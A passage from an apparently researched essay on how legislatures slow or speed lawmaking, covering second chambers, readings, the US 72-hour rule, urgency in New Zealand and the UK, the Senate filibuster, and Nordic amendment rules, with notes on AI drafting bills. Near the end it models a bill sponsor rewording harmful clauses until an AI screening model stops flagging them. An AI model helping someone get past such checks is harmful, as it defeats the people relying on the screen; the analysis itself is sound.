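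The Lords spent little of the delay revising the bill. *Why assisted dying bill is returning to Parliament* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that a group of peers (members of the Lords) tabled hundreds of amendments and were accused of deliberately running down the clock. The Lords agreed to only three amendments before the session ended. With AI, a few peers could delay many bills this way at once. A government can find more time for its own bills, but the sponsor of the assisted dying bill was an ordinary member with no control over Parliament's timetable. For bills of this kind, the power to delay can come close to a veto.

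### How second chambers affect the law

There is only weak evidence that a legislature with two chambers passes fewer laws than one with a single chamber. In *Testing the Logic of Veto Points*, published by Law & Liberty, the political scientist James Rogers describes the four US states that have switched between the two systems. Georgia, Pennsylvania and Vermont passed more laws on average after adding a second chamber, though Georgia's increase was not statistically significant. Nebraska also passed more after abolishing its second chamber in the 1930s. Rogers warns that four cases spread over 150 years are at best illustrative, but they fit the theory that the number of chambers has no systematic effect on the number of laws.

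An American second chamber can increase the number of laws passed because it also writes its own bills. If each chamber passes 100 bills and the other approves 73 of them, 146 become law, compared with 100 from a single chamber working at the same pace.

That approval rate is close to the real one. Brown and Garlick (2023), in *Bicameralism Hinges on Legislative Professionalism*, used the histories of 186,453 bills from 2009 to 2018 to calculate how often second chambers in 44 US states passed bills sent by the first chamber. The average was 73.4%. The rate was about 11 percentage points lower in states with long legislative sessions than in states with short ones (comparing sessions one standard deviation above and below the average). The study compares different states, so something else about states with long sessions could explain part of the gap.

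Utah shows how two chambers work when time is short. Its legislature passes an average of 462 bills in a seven-week session, or about 14 per working day. The median bill that passes gets 6.7 minutes on the floor of the chamber where it started and 4.7 minutes in the other, and voting takes up more than two minutes of each. Brown and Garlick conclude that the two chambers work almost like separate legislatures, each largely trusting the other to have checked its own bills. This division of work makes lawmaking faster.

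If AI let legislators write twice as many bills in a session of the same length, they would have half as much time for each. AI could also help them read the bills, but that may not make up for the lost time. After accounting for session length, Brown and Garlick found no clear relationship between approval rates and either legislators' pay or spending on staff and other support.

Two strong chambers seem to make policy respond less to the public. Ezrow, Fenzl and Hellwig (2023), in *Bicameralism and Policy Responsiveness to Public Opinion*, studied welfare and immigration policy in 15 democracies. When public opinion shifted, governments adjusted policy if one chamber dominated, but not if both were strong. After Belgium moved power from its senate to its lower house in the 1990s, its social policy became more responsive. The researchers found no effect from whether the chambers chose their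 members in the same way, whether similar parties controlled them, or how they settled disagreements.

Whether lower responsiveness is good depends on why opinion shifted. Madison would have wanted a senate to ignore a month of panic but not a lasting change of mind, and low responsiveness could reflect either. Second chambers may also have a political slant in what they block. Mueller, Vatter and Dick (2021) compared 29 wealthy countries and found that stronger second chambers were associated with less state intervention in the economy and more regional autonomy. This correlation may arise because countries that distrust central government are more likely to create strong second chambers.

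There is less evidence on whether second chambers make laws better. Brown and Garlick note that their effects are hard to identify because politicians adapt to the system they work in. In the survey *Bicameralism*, the economist Cecilia Testa weighs the benefits of second chambers against the gridlock they can cause. Testa adds that pressure groups can win favorable laws when the chambers are too busy to consider the consequences.

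### When one party controls both chambers

A party that controls both chambers can settle its disagreements before it introduces a bill. Its members in the second chamber ran on the same platform and often answer to the same leaders, so they have little reason to renegotiate the bill. In the landlord example, both chambers would want about 50 days. Brown and Garlick cite Michael Cutrone and Nolan McCarty, who expect two like-minded chambers to produce almost the same laws as one. Most of the remaining delay is the time the second chamber's own rules require.

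The evidence for this is mixed. *The Impact of Divided Government on Legislative Production* (Rogers, 2005) found that US states passed almost 30% fewer laws when different parties controlled the two chambers. But in Brown and Garlick's data, divided control lowered the second chamber's approval rate by only about 5 or 6 percentage points, and the result was not always statistically significant. Only 9% of their observations had divided chambers, which makes the effect hard to detect. The two studies also measure different things. A party that expects the other chamber to kill a bill may never bring it to a vote, which reduces the number of laws without affecting the approval rate.

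Members of the same party can still obstruct each other. In 2018, when Democrats controlled both chambers in Massachusetts, the senate president held up a bill on horse racing to retaliate against the speaker of the house, who had not acted on one of the senate's priorities. The delay led to a temporary ban on the sport. Rivalries like this can delay a bill that both chambers want to pass, but legislators spend the time bargaining rather than examining the bill.

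A second chamber does least to slow down a united party with majorities in both chambers, which is also the party most able to push a bill through quickly. If that party uses AI to draft a bill in an afternoon, it may already have the votes to pass it. Other rules can still hold it back, such as the 60-vote threshold in the US Senate, which usually makes some members of the minority party veto players too.

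## Multiple readings, minimum intervals and urgent bills

Even a party that controls both chambers has to take its bills through several stages in each. In the UK Parliament and many others modeled on it, the main stages are called readings, because clerks once read bills aloud to members who had no copies. Three readings had become usual in the English House of Commons by the end of the sixteenth century.

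### What happens at each stage

First reading in the Commons is a formality in which a clerk reads out the bill's title and the House orders the bill to be printed. At second reading, members debate the bill's general purpose and vote on whether it should proceed, but they cannot change the text yet. The bill then goes to a committee, usually a small group of members, which works through the clauses and votes on amendments. The whole House can amend the bill again at the report stage. Third reading is a final, usually short debate on the finished text.

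Most of the close reading of a bill happens in committee. In New Zealand, the committee stage falls between first and second reading and lasts six months by default, according to Transparency International New Zealand's *Faster is not better*. Committees customarily give the public about six weeks to make submissions, and members and officials use the rest of the time to study them. A parliament that holds all of a bill's readings in one afternoon still takes every vote, but it leaves no time for this work between readings.

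### Rules that guarantee time to read

Time between stages is only useful to people who have the text, so the US House has a 72-hour rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Availability of Legislative Measures in the House of Representatives (The "72-Hour Rule")* (2025) explains that, for most bills, either the text or the draft of a committee's report on it must be available for 72 hours before the House considers the bill. Until 2019 the requirement was three days, which could run from Monday evening to Wednesday morning.

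A simple majority can waive the 72-hour rule. The House sets the timetable for most important bills in a resolution called a special rule, which normally has to wait until the next legislative day. The majority can pass one special rule to remove that wait and a second to waive the 72 hours, and then pass a bill on the day its text appears. The House can also end one legislative day and begin another the same night. On 23 June 2016 it received a special rule for a spending bill at 1:23 a.m., adjourned at 1:34, met again at 2:30 and took up the special rule at 2:33, 70 minutes after receiving it.

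The majority can also weaken the rule without waiving it. Since 2021 the waiting period has started when a draft goes online, even if nobody has introduced the bill, and a special rule can later change the text without restarting the period. The current majority's leaders say they will normally wait until the third calendar day after posting a major change of this kind, but this is a party protocol that allows exceptions.

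California's version is much harder to avoid. In 2016 voters approved Proposition 54, which bars legislators from passing a bill until its final text has been online for 72 hours. Its supporters wanted to stop "gut and amend" bills, whose contents legislators replace at the last minute. Micheli (2024), in *Can Proposition 54 and the 72-house in Print Rule Be Waived?*, explains that a house can waive the wait only if the governor has declared an emergency and stated in writing that the bill is needed to address it, and two thirds of the house's members vote for the waiver. As of June 2024, legislators had used the waiver on only one day, 16 March 2020, for two emergency spending bills at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

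Legislators have adapted to the rule by publishing amended text before they adopt the amendment. *How Is a Bill ‘In Print’ When It Will Be Amended Days* (Micheli, 2025) cites bills amended on 29 August 2022 whose new text went online on 27 August. This seems harmless, since readers still get 72 hours with the final text.

The rarity of waivers shows that Proposition 54 constrains the legislature, but nobody seems to have tested whether either rule leads to better laws. CalMatters (2016) reported that opponents of the proposition argued interest groups would use the time to lobby legislators and undo delicate deals. As with comment periods, organized groups can make better use of the wait than other people can.

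### A law passed in a day

The UK Parliament passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 in one day, Saturday 12 April (Hansard, *House of Commons*, 2025). The Act lets ministers give orders to steel companies and take control of their assets if they disobey. Members of Parliament (MPs) complained that they saw the bill only 90 minutes before they met at 11 a.m. They had until noon to propose amendments, and debate had to end at 2 p.m. The second reading debate used all of that time, leaving none to debate amendments in committee. The chair explained that, by long-standing practice, MPs do not vote on amendments they have not debated. The Commons approved all ten clauses and the third reading without discussion, and the Lords agreed to the bill later that day without changing it.

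One of the lost amendments was a sunset clause, which MPs from several parties had asked for. Ministers said a fixed end date would weaken their position with British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye. They promised instead to update Parliament every four sitting weeks. Ghazi points out in *Anything but Ironclad* that the Act does not require this.

The government had a serious argument for speed. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told MPs that Jingye was refusing to buy enough raw materials to keep Britain's last blast furnaces running and would have closed them irrevocably. If he was right, a normal timetable would have given the company time to do so. The opposition replied that British Steel had announced its closure plans 16 days earlier, while Parliament was sitting. Even if the government needed the law by mid-April, it could have used some of those days for scrutiny. A government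 that waits until the last moment can create the emergency it then gives as its reason for haste.

The rush also made the law broader. Reynolds said that a bill about British Steel alone would have needed a far more complex procedure, and there was no time for that. So the government wrote a bill about steel companies in general. As the Conservative MP Jeremy Wright pointed out, this gave ministers power over Tata Steel too, although they had no complaint against it.

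### How often parliaments hurry

In 2009, the House of Lords Constitution Committee studied fast-tracked bills and argued that governments should use the procedure only in exceptional circumstances (UK Parliament, *Constitution Committee sets out fast-track legislation proposals*, 2009). The government then accepted that it should justify each case in the bill's explanatory notes and in a statement (UK Parliament, *Lords Committee welcomes adoption of recommendations*, 2010). This requires ministers to give reasons but not to wait. In a later debate on a fast-tracked bill, Baroness Laing, a member of the committee, complained that the government had not answered two of the committee's questions.

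New Zealand has better figures. A minister proposes urgency and gives a reason, and a simple majority can approve it without debating the reason. Some urgency motions only extend sitting hours or let stages follow each other immediately. Others take a bill through every stage at once, with no committee and no public submissions. In the first 940 days of the current parliament, to 2 July 2026, 17.4% of the bills that passed went through every stage this way, according to The Spinoff's *Concern as number of laws rushed through parliament surges*. The figure was 15.5% for the same period under the previous Labour government, and 3.1% in the parliament elected in 2011.

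Transparency International New Zealand leaves out budget bills and some other special cases, and gets 20% of bills for the current parliament and 17% for the previous one, under Labour. If it also counts partial urgency and extended hours, the figures are 59% and 70%. The first comparison matters more for deliberation, because extended hours do not reduce a committee's time.

Louise Upston, who manages the government's business in parliament, defends urgency mainly as a way to get extra sitting hours. She says the vast majority of bills passed under urgency had already been through a committee, and that the government never uses it to avoid scrutiny. Former prime minister Geoffrey Palmer accepts that urgency is sometimes necessary, for example to correct mistakes quickly, but thinks it has become "an instrument of convenience". Upston's defence does not cover bills that skip committee, such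 as one the government took through all stages under urgency in December 2025. That bill almost halved New Zealand's target for cutting methane by 2050. RNZ (2025), the public broadcaster, did not consider it urgent to change a target 25 years away.

A bill can also get very little time in committee. B2B News describes a social security bill introduced in February 2026 and passed two weeks later. The public had two and a half days to comment, and the committee received 855 different submissions and reported in eight days.

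| Waiting period | Normal length | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| US House, time with the text | 72 hours | A simple majority |
| California, time with the final text | 72 hours | The governor in a declared emergency, with two thirds of the house's members |
| California, three readings | 3 separate days in each house | Two thirds of the house's members |
| New Zealand, committee stage | 6 months by default | A simple majority, if a minister proposes it |

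The rules of the European Parliament (2024) require a request for urgent procedure to be in writing and to give reasons, which must be detailed if the request comes from the EU's executive or its member governments. Members can approve a request quickly. On Tuesday 28 April 2026, they agreed by a show of hands to apply the procedure to a proposal that the EU join a claims commission for Ukraine, and set the vote on the proposal for Thursday, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament applies urgent procedure to International Claims Commission for Ukraine* (2026). The EU had signed the underlying agreement four months earlier, so the text was not entirely new to members.

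### Whether rushed laws need more corrections

Rushed laws plausibly contain more mistakes. In the steel debate, the opposition asked why the bill applied to England and Wales when one clause mentioned only England, which is the kind of question a committee would normally settle. But there seems to be no study of whether parliaments correct rushed laws more often than other laws.

Such a study would be difficult, partly because governments often rush a bill to correct an older law. An appendix to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* lists fast-tracked bills since 1974 and gives this as one reason for them. A 1982 bill, for example, undid the unintended effects of a 1975 repeal. Many urgent laws also deal with a passing crisis, so parliaments may amend them because the crisis has changed. A fair comparison would match bills by length and subject and count only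 the amendments that fix errors.

### What AI drafting has saved so far

The largest claim of faster lawmaking comes from the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to draft laws and suggest updates to them. The Tribune reported that the system would speed up lawmaking, from research to enactment, by up to 70%. That figure is a target, and the government does not seem to have published any measured saving. The country is unusually well placed to meet the target because few people have to agree to a draft. Its rulers and cabinet make the laws, and its national council mainly advises.

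AI is already common in parliaments. *From Shadow to Institutional AI* (Rey, 2026) cites preliminary Inter-Parliamentary Union data in which 88% of parliaments reported using it. In the US Congress, one Republican aide told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he writes amendments to spending bills with Microsoft's Copilot. House conservatives have built a "Byrd Bot" that drafts provisions meant to qualify for a budget procedure that avoids the Senate's 60-vote threshold (Bloomberg Government, *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan*, 2026).

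So far, some of the time AI saves in drafting bills seems to become extra work for others. The House has an office of lawyers who turn members' ideas into legal text. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) cites one anonymous person who advised the office and who estimated, speaking to Politico, that it spends longer fixing AI-drafted bills than it would take to write them from scratch. Gizmodo reports that requests to the office were 72% higher in 2025 than two years earlier, but that figure does not show how many involved AI.

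Even small errors can matter. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* gives the example of a draft that defines "state" as the 50 states, which would exclude Washington, DC and tribal nations from a federal program. Staff who leave the drafting to AI also learn less about the issue, so the sponsoring office may understand the bill less well when debate begins.

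In the European Parliament, staff have found AI-written amendments that cite laws that do not exist. *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws* (Kitson, 2026) reports that legal experts there needed two days to show that one piece of AI-generated advice was wrong. At that pace, a team could refute one such claim in a 72-hour interval, while AI could produce hundreds. A California lawmaker has proposed an amendment to stop AI from being used to write the state's laws, according to WBAA's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). Such a ban would be hard to enforce against a lobbyist who emails a legislator a finished draft.

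### Reading a long bill in 72 hours

AI can also help members keep up. The House's lawyers have a tool that shows how a bill would change existing law, and it returns an error rather than a guess when it cannot determine where a change belongs. AI summaries have been less successful. The Congressional Research Service tested six models on about 1,000 bills over two years, and fewer than 3% of the results met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026). Those standards cover coherence and relevance as well as accuracy. Models improved greatly during the two years, so the best current ones would probably do better.

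Even an imperfect model could help aides find many more of the harmful clauses in a very long bill. Suppose three aides each read 20 pages an hour for ten hours a day. In 72 hours they can read 1,800 pages, or half of a 3,600-page bill. If the bill contains 20 harmful clauses and the aides pick pages at random, they will find about 10. Suppose instead that a model flags 1,200 pages, which contain 17 of the 20 clauses. The aides can read all of those pages and a random quarter of the rest, and will find about 18.

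If the bill's sponsor has instead tested and reworded the clauses until the model flags none of them, the aides spend two thirds of their time on harmless pages and find only about 5 of the clauses.

| What the aides read | Clauses found if the sponsor has not tested the model | Clauses found if the sponsor has |
|---|---|---|
| Half the bill, at random | 10 | 10 |
| Flagged pages and a random quarter of the rest | 18 | 5 |
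| Flagged pages only | 17 | 0 |

Members who use AI to read a bill should therefore keep some time to read pages that the model marks as harmless, and use a model that the sponsor could not have tested.

The intervals are also for more than reading. The legal scholar Mauro Zamboni distinguishes between helping legislators gather and organize knowledge and making the legislative judgment itself, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026). On the morning of the steel debate, AI could have helped MPs check a five-page bill in 90 minutes and draft amendments before noon, but they still would not have had a vote on the sunset clause, because the timetable left no time to debate it.

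## The filibuster and other supermajority rules

The UK government could end the steel debate at 2 p.m. because a majority in the Commons controls the timetable. A simple majority in the US Senate usually has no such power. Senators can speak for as long as they like on most questions, and no motion lets a simple majority end debate on a bill and vote on passing it. A filibuster is the use of this freedom, or of other delaying tactics, to keep a measure from coming to a vote.

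### How the Senate ends a debate

Senators can end a filibuster through cloture, a vote to limit debate. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* describes the steps. Sixteen senators submit a motion, and the Senate normally votes on it two session days later. Three fifths of all senators, normally 60, must vote for it. The Senate can then spend up to 30 more hours on the question, including roll calls. During that time, senators can offer only amendments that are relevant to the bill and were submitted in writing before the cloture vote.

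Opponents can usually filibuster a bill twice, first when the majority leader moves to take it up and again when the Senate considers it. The table shows roughly the fastest timetable if opponents use all the time available, the Senate sits every day and through the night, and both cloture votes succeed.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Monday, noon | The leader moves to take up the bill, and supporters submit a cloture motion |
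| Wednesday, noon | 60 senators vote for cloture, and up to 30 hours begin |
| Thursday, 6 p.m. | A simple majority takes up the bill, and supporters submit a second cloture motion |
| Saturday, noon | 60 senators vote for cloture, and up to 30 hours begin |
| Sunday, 6 p.m. | A simple majority passes the bill |

A minority that loses every vote can therefore still delay the majority by about six days. Supporters can shorten the delay with help from the other party. The Congressional Research Service's *Invoking Cloture in the Senate* describes an option the Senate added in 2013. If both party leaders and seven more senators from each side sign the first cloture motion, the Senate votes on it the next session day and skips the 30 hours that would otherwise follow.

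### A threshold with little debate

Most filibusters involve no long speeches. Since the 1970s, the threat of one has been enough to stop a bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *What's the 'Nuclear Option' to Kill the Filibuster?* (2025). A leader who knows that 41 senators will vote against cloture may never bring the bill up, so nobody has to argue against it in public. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat who wants to end the filibuster, calls this "blocking legislation while sitting at home" in a letter quoted in Mesa's *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* (2026).

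Long speeches do not guarantee deliberation. For most of the day, Senate rules let senators speak on subjects other than the bill. Strom Thurmond spoke for 24 hours and 18 minutes against the Civil Rights Act of 1957, which the Senate then passed.

The threshold does force the majority to bargain. The Congressional Research Service notes that, to avoid a filibuster, a bill's sponsors may accept changes they dislike. In early 2026, after federal agents killed two US citizens in Minnesota, Democrats refused to fund the immigration agencies without reforms such as body cameras. Michigan Public's *Under pressure from President Trump, can the filibuster survive 2026?* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security shut down on 14 February and that airport security staff went weeks without pay. In late March the Senate unanimously agreed to fund the department except the disputed agencies.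 But weeks of talks produced no deal on the reforms, and Republicans looked for a way to fund those agencies without Democratic votes.

Unlike the House of Lords' power to delay a bill, a filibuster does not expire. A Senate minority can block a bill until some of its members change sides or lose their seats. The 60-vote threshold is therefore closer to a veto than to a temporary delay. Any deliberation it produces comes from the search for extra votes, which drafting a bill faster with AI does not supply.

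### Ways around the 60 votes

The Senate had no way to end a filibuster by vote until 1917, when it adopted cloture with a threshold of two thirds of the senators voting. According to the U.S. Senate's *About Filibusters and Cloture*, cloture succeeded only five times in the next four decades. In 1975 the Senate lowered the threshold to three fifths of all senators. Absent senators now count against cloture, which limits how much the change helped the majority. If only 80 senators vote, cloture still requires 60 votes, compared with 54 under the old rule.

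Budget reconciliation avoids the 60-vote threshold. Congress first passes a budget resolution that tells committees to change spending, taxes or borrowing. The law limits Senate debate on the resulting bill to 20 hours, so its supporters do not need cloture. But senators can have provisions struck out if their effect on the budget is merely incidental to some other aim, unless 60 senators vote to keep them. The more policies that AI tools such as the House conservatives' "Byrd Bot" can rewrite to pass this test, the less the threshold protects the minority. In spring 2026 Republicans took the first step towards using reconciliation to fund the disputed immigration agencies, according to the Daily Herald's *A long-standing Senate tradition is being quietly undermined*.

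The Congressional Review Act, which delays major rules for 60 days, also lets Congress overturn some agency actions by simple majority. The Daily Herald reports that the Senate voted 50–49 that spring to overturn a Biden administration ban on mining on federal land in Minnesota. Democrats complained that the Act did not cover such orders. Thom Tillis, one of two Republicans who voted no, warned that Democrats would use the Act the same way in the future.

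The Senate has also stopped requiring 60 votes for nominations. Democrats ended the requirement for most nominees in 2013, and Republicans did so for the Supreme Court in 2017. The minority could still slow nominees down by insisting on separate votes and, for most lower-level posts, up to two hours of debate each. On 11 September 2025, Majority Leader John Thune moved to weaken that power too, by letting the Senate confirm many lower-level nominees as a group. Rapallo's *The Accelerating Assault on Minority Rights in Congress* places this step in a wider trend against the minority party. A week later, the Senate confirmed 48 nominees together, who could have required up to 96 hours of debate if considered separately.

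### How a majority can reinterpret the rule

Senators who want to change the text of the cloture rule may first have to end a filibuster against the change, which takes two thirds of those voting, or 67 if everyone votes. In 2013, 2017 and 2025, the majority avoided this by voting to reinterpret the rule without changing its text, a move senators call the nuclear option.

Senators could end the filibuster for bills by overturning a ruling on cloture, the vote to end debate. One senator would claim that cloture on a bill takes only a simple majority. The presiding officer would reject the claim because the rule requires three fifths of senators. The senator would appeal to the full Senate, which can overturn the ruling by simple majority and set a binding precedent. In 2013, 52 senators voted to do this for most nominations.

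The Congressional Research Service notes that a simple majority can decide a disputed point of order that the presiding officer submits to the Senate, but ending debate on it may take three fifths. Majority leaders therefore raise the point of order when the rules allow no debate on an appeal of the presiding officer's ruling, such as just after a failed cloture vote. The maneuver can take less than a day.

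The Senate's 60-vote threshold lasts only as long as enough members of the majority want to keep it. The same is true of the House of Lords' power to delay bills. A Commons majority shortened that delay in 1949, but doing so took about two years.

### The SAVE America Act

In 2026 President Trump pressed the Senate to end the filibuster for the SAVE America Act. The bill would require people to prove their citizenship when they register to vote, for example with a passport, and to show photo identification when they vote. Republicans say it would stop undocumented immigrants from voting, and Democrats say it would keep eligible citizens from doing so. The House passed the bill by 218 votes to 213 on 11 February, but Republicans held only 53 Senate seats, fewer than the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster.

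Some Republicans wanted to require a talking filibuster, in which Democrats would have to hold the floor. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Republicans Don’t Need Cloture to Overcome SAVE America Act Filibuster* (2026) describes the idea. Each senator can make only two speeches on the same question in one legislative day, and a legislative day can last for weeks if the Senate doesn't adjourn. Once opponents run out of speeches, a simple majority can pass the bill. If 47 Democrats each gave two five-hour speeches, the speeches would take 470 hours, or almost 20 days without a break.

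It could take far longer, because each amendment is a new question on which every senator can speak twice. Republicans could end debate on an amendment by voting to kill it, but only if they stayed united. Thune said they would need 50 votes to defeat every amendment and did not have them, according to JURIST's *Senate bill requiring proof of citizenship stalls after procedural negotiations fail*. With AI, a minority could draft a thousand amendments in an afternoon and aim many of them at issues that divide the majority. At 15 minutes a vote, defeating them would take 250 hours. AI could also write the speeches, but senators would still have to deliver them in person.

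Trump threatened not to sign any other bill until Congress passed this one. Republican senators Mike Lee and John Cornyn, who had defended the filibuster, came out against it. In July the White House said the president's patience was running out, and Thune replied that someone should "get the votes" (Alic and Lim, *Thune retorts after White House says Trump patience is dwindling*, 2026). Thune also said Republicans were "not getting rid of the legislative filibuster" (Democracy Docket, *Thune rejects Trump’s calls to nix the filibuster and Senate recess*, 2026). Trump tried again in September, without success.

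Democrats then gained nine Senate seats in the November elections and will hold 56 from January. By 21 November, Vespa (2026) had described the bill's collapse in *John Thune*, which Thune blamed partly on influencers. As of early December, the bill has not become law. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to start again in both chambers.

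The filibuster has survived for now. On 1 December Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their Senate leader over Van Hollen, by 38 votes to 12. Stella (2026) reports in *Schumer evades question on ending filibuster after being elected Democratic Senate leader* that Schumer has not committed to keeping or ending it. Democrats could end it with 51 of their 56 votes, but Greene (2026) reports in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* that they are divided. They would also gain little from ending it before January 2029, because Trump can veto their bills until then. Mesa does not expect a decisive confrontation over the issue before the 2028 election.

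If Republicans had ended the filibuster in the spring, as they could have, they would now be about to face a Democratic majority without it. Michigan Public reported in April that some of them had anticipated this. Their uncertainty about the next election worked like one of Vermeule's veil-of-ignorance rules.

### Protection, stability and gridlock

Defenders of the 60-vote threshold argue that it protects minorities and stops each new narrow majority from reversing the last one's laws. Angus King, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, voted to weaken the filibuster in 2022 but has since changed his mind. Without the filibuster, he told the Daily Herald, the country would have the voting bill "or something worse", as well as a national abortion ban. The stability argument is plausible, since the threshold makes laws harder to repeal as well as to pass, but it protects bad laws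 as much as good ones.

The filibuster also protects minorities of senators, who may not represent vulnerable minorities of citizens. Southern senators used filibusters to block civil rights bills, including bills against lynching, and the Senate did not overcome a filibuster to pass a major civil rights bill until 1964. Gréta Bedekovics of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, calculates that the 21 least populous states have 11% of the population but 42 senators, enough to block a bill. Those states elect senators from both parties, however, so the senators behind an actual filibuster usually represent many more people.

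Critics blame the threshold for gridlock. Dick Durbin, a Democrat who is retiring after three decades in the Senate, says it has shut down most of the chamber's legislative activity. However, Mesa notes that Schumer's four years as majority leader, from 2021 to 2025, were among the Senate's more productive stretches, even though the threshold for bills was in place throughout. Parties also disagree internally, as in 2022, when two Democrats stopped their party from weakening the filibuster to pass a voting rights bill.

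Senators Steve Daines, a Republican, and Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, say that deliberation has "all but ground to a halt" over the past 50 years (Krakoff, 2026, *Daines, Merkley Announce Sweeping Bipartisan Proposal to “Save the Senate”*). They would keep the 60-vote threshold for passing most bills but end cloture votes on taking up a bill and on amendments. They would also cut the debate after cloture from 30 hours to 12 and let some bipartisan bills pass by simple majority. These changes would save time that senators now spend waiting and might let more amendments reach a vote. The plan needs 67 votes, and it is unlikely to succeed soon, according to Roll Call's *‘Save the Senate’?* (2026).

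### Whether gridlock moves power to executives

Scheuerman argues that power shifts to executives when society speeds up. Gridlock could have the same effect even without that speedup. When Congress cannot pass a law on a new problem, a president can issue an order that stretches an old law to cover it. Agencies and courts then adjust to the order, and the next president can replace it without asking Congress. AI would add to this shift in power if it made such orders quicker to draft and justify.

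In March 2025, for example, before the House passed the SAVE America Act, President Trump tried to change voting rules without Congress by ordering officials to require proof of citizenship on the federal voter registration form. A federal judge blocked the order, preventing a shift in power from Congress to the president.

The filibuster matters less when Congress wants to reverse something a president has done. The president can veto the bill, and Congress then needs two thirds of each chamber to override the veto, or 67 senators if all vote. That is more than the 60 needed for cloture, so ending the filibuster would not help. Ending it would help Congress only when the president was willing to sign the bill, for example to pass a law on AI before an agency improvised its own rules.

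Ending the filibuster could also strengthen a president whose party controls Congress. Trump wanted it gone in 2026 because it obstructed his agenda. The overall effect on executive power therefore depends on whether Congress would use its new freedom to limit the president or to pass what the president asks for. With united parties, Congress seems more likely to pass what the president asks for whenever one party holds both branches.

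### A supermajority rule that only delayed

For most of the twentieth century, one third of Finland's members of parliament, or 67 of 200, could postpone an ordinary bill until after the next election. Under this supermajority rule, a government needed broad support to act at once. But the minority could not block a bill permanently, because the new parliament could pass it by simple majority. Finland shortened the delay in 1987 and abolished the rule for most bills in 1992.

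A similar rule in the US would have delayed the SAVE America Act until after the November elections, in which voters gave the Senate to its opponents. It would also have delayed the Democrats' 2022 voting rights bill until after that November's elections, in which Democrats lost the House. Both bills would probably still have failed, but because of how people voted rather than because their supporters were short of 60 senators. Such a rule gives the public a say that the filibuster does not, but a determined minority can use it to delay any bill, including an urgent one.

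## Constitutional amendments that need repeated votes or an election

Finland dropped that rule for most ordinary bills, but its constitutional amendments still normally wait for an election. One parliament approves an amendment, and the next can adopt it. Sweden, Norway, Denmark and the Netherlands also put an election between the start of an amendment and its adoption.

| Country | Before the election | After the election |
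|---|---|---|
| Sweden, until April 2027 | Simple majority | Simple majority |
| Sweden, from April 2027 | Half of all members | Two thirds of all members |
| Finland | Simple majority | Two thirds of the votes |
| Netherlands | Simple majority in both chambers | Two thirds of the votes in both chambers |
| Norway | Proposal only, no vote | Two thirds of the votes |
| Denmark | Simple majority | Simple majority, then a referendum |

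Members of Norway's parliament must submit a proposed amendment in the first three years of a four-year term. This gives voters about a year to consider it before they elect the parliament that will decide. In Denmark, the government has to call an election if it wants to proceed after the first vote. The new parliament must pass the same text, which then needs a majority in a referendum and yes votes from at least 40% of the whole electorate. Denmark last amended its constitution in 1953.

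Finland allows an exception. If five sixths of the votes favor treating an amendment as urgent, the sitting parliament can adopt it at once by a two-thirds majority. Parliament used this procedure in 2018 to permit more surveillance of private communications for national security.

### What an election adds to a wait

Italy requires repeated votes on a constitutional amendment but no election between them. Each chamber votes twice, at least three months apart, usually with the same members. In 2016 they approved Prime Minister Matteo Renzi's plan to weaken the senate. The plan had not won two-thirds majorities in the second votes, so a referendum was possible, and about 59% of voters rejected it. Months of repeated votes had either not revealed how unpopular the plan was or not changed enough members' minds.

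An election between the two votes replaces some members and lets voters who dislike an amendment support parties that promise to reject it. The sponsors also cannot be sure they will control the second vote.

Voters may not pay much attention to the amendment, however. Someone who cares most about taxes may vote for a party despite disliking its constitutional plans. A referendum lets voters decide on the amendment separately from choosing a party. In New York, two successively elected legislatures must pass an amendment before it goes to a referendum. Legislators there passed an equal rights amendment in July 2022 and again in January 2023, and voters approved it in November 2024.

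### How Sweden changed its own amendment rule

Sweden's two votes on a constitutional amendment are meant to allow time for reflection and make sure that members have thought through the consequences, according to *Constitutional amendments pending decision* by the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament. The Riksdag has just used this procedure to make constitutional amendments harder to pass.

An all-party committee proposed the change in March 2023, and the government introduced a bill in April 2025. *Political Consensus in the Balance* (Ruotsi, 2025) explains that under the old rule, two simple majorities of the members voting were enough. The bill required half of all members at the first vote and two thirds of all members at the second. It also strengthened the independence of the courts. Its stated aim was to protect Sweden's democracy at a time when other European democracies were weakening.

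The Sweden Democrats, a nationalist party that had backed the committee's proposal, turned against the new threshold in May 2025, arguing that it could block urgent reforms. Some experts objected more narrowly that the threshold would apply to minor technical changes as well as to those affecting the protection of democracy. They wanted stricter rules only for the most important provisions. The government replied that it would be extremely hard to decide which provisions those were.

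The Riksdag passed the bill for the first time on 1 October 2025. Swedish law lets a third of the members, or 117 of 349, force a referendum on a pending amendment, held on the same day as the election. The Sweden Democrats asked for one, but on 21 October only 70 members supported the request and 257 opposed it (Riksdag, 2025). In *Säkerställande av folkets medgivande vid grundlagsändringar*, two of the party's members, Eklöf and Farivar, proposed making such referendums compulsory.

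The Riksdag held the second vote on 4 November, after the September 2026 election. *Sweden Locks In Democratic Safeguards* (Teige, 2026) reports that the amendment passed by 284 votes to 61 and takes effect on 1 April 2027. The majority exceeded the 233 votes the new rule will require, so it met the test it set for later parliaments. Once the rule takes effect, any 117 members will be able to block an amendment outright, rather than only send it to the voters.

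The whole process took more than three and a half years, but only 13 months passed between the two votes. The gap was much longer or shorter for other recent amendments. *Riksdagen ger grönt ljus till flera grundlagsändringar* (Karpmyr, 2026) gives the dates of the first votes on two others that the Riksdag adopted the same day, and *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (Riksdag, 2026) gives both dates for a package the Riksdag adopted a week later.

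| Amendment | First vote | Second vote | Time between votes |
|---|---|---|---|
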